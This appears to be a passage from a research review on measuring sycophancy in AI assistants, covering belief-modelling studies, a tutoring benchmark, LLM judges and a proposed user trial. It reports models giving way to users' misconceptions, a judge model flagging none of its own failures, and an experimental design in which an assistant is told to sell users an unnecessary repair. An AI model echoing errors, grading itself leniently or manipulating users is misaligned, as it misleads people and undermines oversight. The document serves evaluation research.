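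An assistant can also seem to model a person's beliefs when it is only predicting from their demographic group. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) reports that demographic information and a person's earlier statements both tend to improve predictions, though accuracy remains moderate. Models often exaggerate how much group identity shapes beliefs. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in answers models gave on their behalf. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for people whose views are unusual for their group.

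Testers can check whether each stored belief follows from what the user wrote. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) does this for ChatGPT's memories, using a scale from 5 for "directly stated" to 1 for "unsupported or contradicted". One memory it lists under beliefs is that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Such an entry could score 5 for accuracy, yet it describes a vulnerability that the assistant probably shouldn't store.

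The assistant must also be able to report a belief without endorsing or correcting it. If a user asks for a summary of what they have said about the package, the assistant should say that they think it is missing. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) finds that models often fact-check such statements instead of acknowledging the belief. An instruction can suppress the fact-checking, but it could also suppress corrections the user needs.

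Testing calibration requires a larger sample. If an assistant is well calibrated, users hold about 80% of the beliefs to which it assigns a probability of 80%. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated how likely learners were to get their next step right. Its estimates were too high by 0.325 on average, and by 0.468 when it had more context. They were also fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question, so getting the same estimate twice is not evidence that it is right.

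Finally, the estimate should move in the right direction. If the user writes "oh, it's in the other environment", the probability that they think the package is missing should drop sharply. Testers can check the size of the change only where they know the correct answer. On such problems in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models without a reasoning mode updated badly, while modern reasoning models came close to Bayes' rule. But a model that calculates well can still misjudge how people react to an argument. The models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) agreed only slightly with human-verified records of whether an argument had persuaded someone, so an assistant may record that it has corrected a false belief when it hasn't.

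### Separating echoing from updating

An assistant that changes its estimate after hearing a user's opinion may be echoing the user or learning from them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving a model the same evidence in three versions. The first contains no opinion, the second adds that a named third party believes the claim, and the third adds that the user believes it. If the estimate shifts more in the third version than in the second, the extra shift is due to who holds the opinion.

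Suppose a model has seen only an error message. Asked for its estimates one at a time, it gives a probability of 0.2 that a package is missing before seeing the error. It also says that this error would appear 90% of the time if the package were missing and 30% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, its probability after seeing the error should be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

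The table shows how the model might answer the three versions. BASIL measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that a given change in probability counts for more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

| Version | Stated probability | Shift from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 0.43 | |
| "Olivia believes the package is missing" | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| "I believe the package is missing" | 0.65 | 0.62 |

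BASIL's second measure is the distance from the Bayesian answer, which here grows from 0 to 0.22. Deferring to the user can also reduce this distance. If the model had underreacted to the error message and said 0.25, and the user's opinion had then raised this to 0.40, the model would have moved closer to the Bayesian answer of 0.43. In most of the models Atwell and colleagues tested, the user's opinion usually increased the error where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where the model had underreacted.

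One study measured how much more models shifted their answers when an opinion belonged to the user rather than a third party. The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The extra shift for a user's opinion, in log-odds, was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 52%. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, it was 1.16, which would move 50% to 76%. GPT-4o-mini's total shift was 0.40, but 0.32 of this also appeared when the opinion belonged to a third party. Without the third-party version, the whole shift would have been attributed to deference to the user.

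BASIL has two limits. It tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, so a model with absurd but consistent estimates would do well. Its Bayesian answer also uses only the evidence in the scenario and gives no weight to the opinion of Olivia or the user. This makes sense when neither of them knows anything the model doesn't. But a user sitting at the computer usually knows more than a stranger like Olivia, and BASIL would count it as an error if the model justifiably gave that user's opinion some weight. Testers could fix the second limit by varying what the user has been able to see and calculating how much weight the opinion deserves in each case.

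Testers could also add a version in which the claim comes from the assistant's own earlier reply, since an assistant may trust its own claims too much, as well as its user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in an answer was better calibrated when the user had supplied the answer than when the assistant had.

One of Atwell and colleagues' training experiments shows why tests should measure more than the effect of the user's opinion. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule, and the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12. However, the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model still deferred to people, whether or not they were the user.

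### Testing replies under pressure

Users mostly read sentences rather than probabilities, so testers also need to examine what an assistant writes when a user pushes back. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) presents EduFrameTrap, a benchmark for this with 360 misconceptions from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science.

In each dialogue, a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The student does this in one of three ways, by using advanced jargon that doesn't apply to the lesson, appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or asking the tutor to spare their feelings. The student speaks with low, medium or high confidence, so each misconception appears in nine dialogues. Kasneci and Kasneci score the tutor's second reply.

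The final test used 252 of the misconceptions and produced 4,529 usable replies from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tutors gave way in 14.1% of these replies. The two models gave way at almost the same overall rate but had different weaknesses.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea to spare feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

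Claude gave way to jargon in 27% of dialogues when the student was tentative, but in only 12–14% when the student was more confident, so a developer who tested only insistent students would have missed its worst result. The student's confidence made little difference for GPT-5.2.

Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher. If a pupil's notes define the natural numbers as starting at 1, the tutor should use that definition even if the tutor would normally start at 0. If the notes say to add the denominators when adding fractions, the tutor should explain that the notes are wrong, or that the pupil may have copied them incorrectly. Kasneci and Kasneci count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor should correct at that level.

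That definition answers the objection in principle, but the benchmark contains no students whose notes are right, so a tutor that rejected every appeal to a teacher would get a perfect score. Pairing each false claim with a legitimate convention would expose such a tutor.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use a grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid, so it doesn't penalise warranted agreement. But they label the claims in their 3,298 test messages as invalid, contested or unverifiable, never as plainly valid, so the messages are of little use for testing whether an assistant is too stubborn.

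Their experiment includes a useful control, a profile of somebody else. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so extra personal text alone didn't cause the increase.

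### Can language models judge the replies?

Most of these tests use language models to grade thousands of replies. In EduFrameTrap, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each graded both tutors.

| Judge | GPT-5.2 replies flagged | Claude replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 13.9% |

A warm reply that corrects a mistake can look much like one that gives way to it. When GPT-5.2 judged its own replies, it flagged none of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. GPT-5.2 also missed most of Claude's failures, so its general leniency explains much of the result, though it may have been especially lenient towards its own style.

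The judges could also be wrong when they agreed. Kasneci and Kasneci checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found 10 in which both had missed a failure. If the same share holds for all such replies, the true rate of giving way is about 23% instead of 14%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 30%.

Judges do better when the question is clearer. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), language models tutored simulated students, and each student then got a new problem. On 100 clear dialogues, human raters decided that 88% of the students had understood, and four language-model judges gave figures between 85% and 89%. A program that looked only for the exact answer counted 52%. Ruan and colleagues also found strong agreement between human experts and a judge that used a checklist for each scenario.

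A badly written checklist can reward the behaviour it should detect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for criteria to grade "supportiveness", the criteria penalised replies that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model on criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and on criteria that emphasised the opposite values. Training on the first kind produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on the second, averaged over 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect.

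Developers should use judges from more than one company, report each judge's results separately, and have people check a random sample of replies, including some the judges agree on. These people should not know which assistant wrote each reply.

### Measuring people instead of replies

Even a perfect judge of replies can miss harm to the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle in which 557 people tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2".

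In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
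| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions left people about as wrong and as confident as one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Another version, told to be agreeable and make people feel intelligent, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than praise.

A calculation shows why confirming examples are so misleading. Suppose the sequences use only even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed. There are 1,000 such sequences, and 8 of them increase by 2. A user who thinks the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit its rule will reason that 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the rule is "increases by 2", but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the rule allows any even numbers. For that user, the example makes the narrow rule 125 times more likely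 relative to the broad one. But if the chatbot chose the example to fit the user's guess, it is no evidence for that guess. A sequence picked at random from all 1,000 would have contradicted the narrow rule 99.2% of the time.

Each confirming sequence also fits the true rule, so a judge checking the chatbot's examples for factual errors would find none. Detecting the harm requires measuring what people believe afterwards.

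The size of the effect is less certain. The puzzle was abstract, had little at stake, and took about five minutes. In the group that saw random sequences, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. If a similar share gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate for random sequences would drop to about 25%, still roughly four times the rate for the ordinary chatbot.

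Researchers have to interpret accuracy and confidence together, because a 57-point drop in confidence is good for someone whose guess was wrong but harmful for someone who was right. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) provides suitable questions, which ask people to rate how true a statement is and, on a separate scale, how confident they are in that rating. Ratings before and after a conversation can't show which message changed someone's mind, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out. Researchers can ask after every turn, but should also include a group that answers only at the beginning and end, because the extra questions might make people think harder than usual.

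Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a highly sycophantic one 4.47. A company that selected assistants by these ratings would tend to choose the sycophantic one.

The most important lesson from tutoring is to test people later and without help. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base looked successful until they took an exam without it, and the effects of political conversations with AI shrank greatly over several months. A suitable test of an assistant would be to ask the user a week later why the program had failed, then give them a new problem that depends on the same idea, such as a program that reads its settings from a different folder than the one the user edited. The questions should match what the assistant tried to correct, because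 a general computing exam would not show the gain.

Users' confidence should also match their unaided performance. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students' self-assessments with their scores on problems they solved without help. Self-assessments were about right for 43% of students with guided use of a language model, 39% of those with unrestricted use and 33% of those without one.

Simulated users can't replace these tests. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, tutors given the wrong diagnosis of a student's misconception did as well (81%) as tutors given the right one (77%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have corrected themselves regardless of what the tutor wrote. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes that a simulated student should give up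 a misconception only when the feedback addresses it. Until simulated students reliably do this, they are more useful for finding obvious failures than for estimating how much people will learn.

### A trial that could tell the explanations apart

The following trial would test whether a user-belief model reduces echoing, and whether it makes manipulation easier. Participants repair simulated computers with an assistant's help. Before each conversation, they read a note containing some of the evidence, then rate how likely each possible cause of the fault is and explain why. The researchers randomly decide whether the note points to the true cause or a false one. Some notes that point to the true cause contain a decisive fact the assistant can't see, so a good assistant must sometimes change its mind.

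The researchers also randomly assign each participant to one of four groups.

| Group | What the assistant receives besides the conversation |
|---|---|
| No user model | Nothing |
| Correct | The participant's own ratings and explanation |
| Shuffled | Those of someone who believed the opposite, labelled as this participant's |
| Editable | The same shuffled record, after the participant has seen it and had a chance to change it |

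Every participant opens with the same neutral request for help, because stating their belief in the first message would give every assistant much the same information. The researchers instruct the assistant to help half of each group find the cause and to sell the other half a paid repair that is never necessary. They log the assistant's own estimate of the cause before it sees the record and again after the conversation.

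The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results for the honest assistant. The first row is for the group without a user model, and the other rows are possible results for the correct record.

| Result | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| No user model | 50% | 90% |
| Less echoing | 65% | 90% |
| Mere stubbornness | 65% | 75% |
| More echoing | 40% | 95% |

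A trial that included only mistaken users couldn't distinguish an assistant that echoes users less from one that is stubborn. If half of the users begin right, the stubborn assistant's overall rate is 70%, the same as without a user model, because it gains 15 points among users who began wrong and loses 15 among those who began right.

The researchers would also have to read the replies. If an assistant clearly explained the true cause and the user didn't believe it, the assistant failed to persuade the user but didn't echo the mistake. If the reply endorsed the user's mistake, the researchers could check the logged estimates to see whether the assistant had come to share it.

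The shuffled record tests whether the content of the user model matters, much as another user's beliefs did on BASIS. If the shuffled record helps as much as the correct one, the benefit probably comes from prompting the assistant to consider what users might believe. If it does harm and editing it removes the harm, people can usefully correct their records. The researchers should also check whether participants edit the record to get more agreeable answers.

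For the assistant selling repairs, the main outcome is how many people buy one. Suppose 20% buy without a user model, 35% with the correct record and 20% with the shuffled one. That would mean accurate knowledge of the user made the sales pitch more effective. If 35% buy in every group, the instructions account for the result and the user model has no effect. Moore and colleagues argue that researchers can't separate these explanations unless they control what the persuader knows about its target.

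An assistant could raise sales by persuading people openly, so a higher sales rate alone doesn't prove manipulation. Researchers should show buyers the facts the assistant left out, tell them about its instructions and let them choose again. If many change their minds, their original choices depended on something the assistant had hidden.

A dishonest operator might also behave well at first to win trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI persuader first built a helpful or mixed record. In one comparison, the persuader's assigned position was correct in 63% of first trials but 49% of final ones, so the researchers had to adjust for the truth of each claim. The repair trial could include some honest tasks before the sales pitch and keep the same mix of true and false notes throughout.

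The groups that were not misled would return a week later to answer questions without the assistant and troubleshoot a new fault. The researchers should correct the misled participants immediately, even though this rules out a delayed test for them.

Showing that an assistant doesn't harm users who are right takes more people than showing that it helps users who are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 people in each group. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% among users who began right, they would need about 680 such users in each group. With 170 per group, they would miss that fall about seven times in ten, and the assistant's developers might conclude that they had reduced echoing without harming users who were right. About half of the participants would begin right, so a full trial with eight groups (four user models,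 each tested with two sets of instructions) would need about 10,900 people. That is far fewer than the 77,000 in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.
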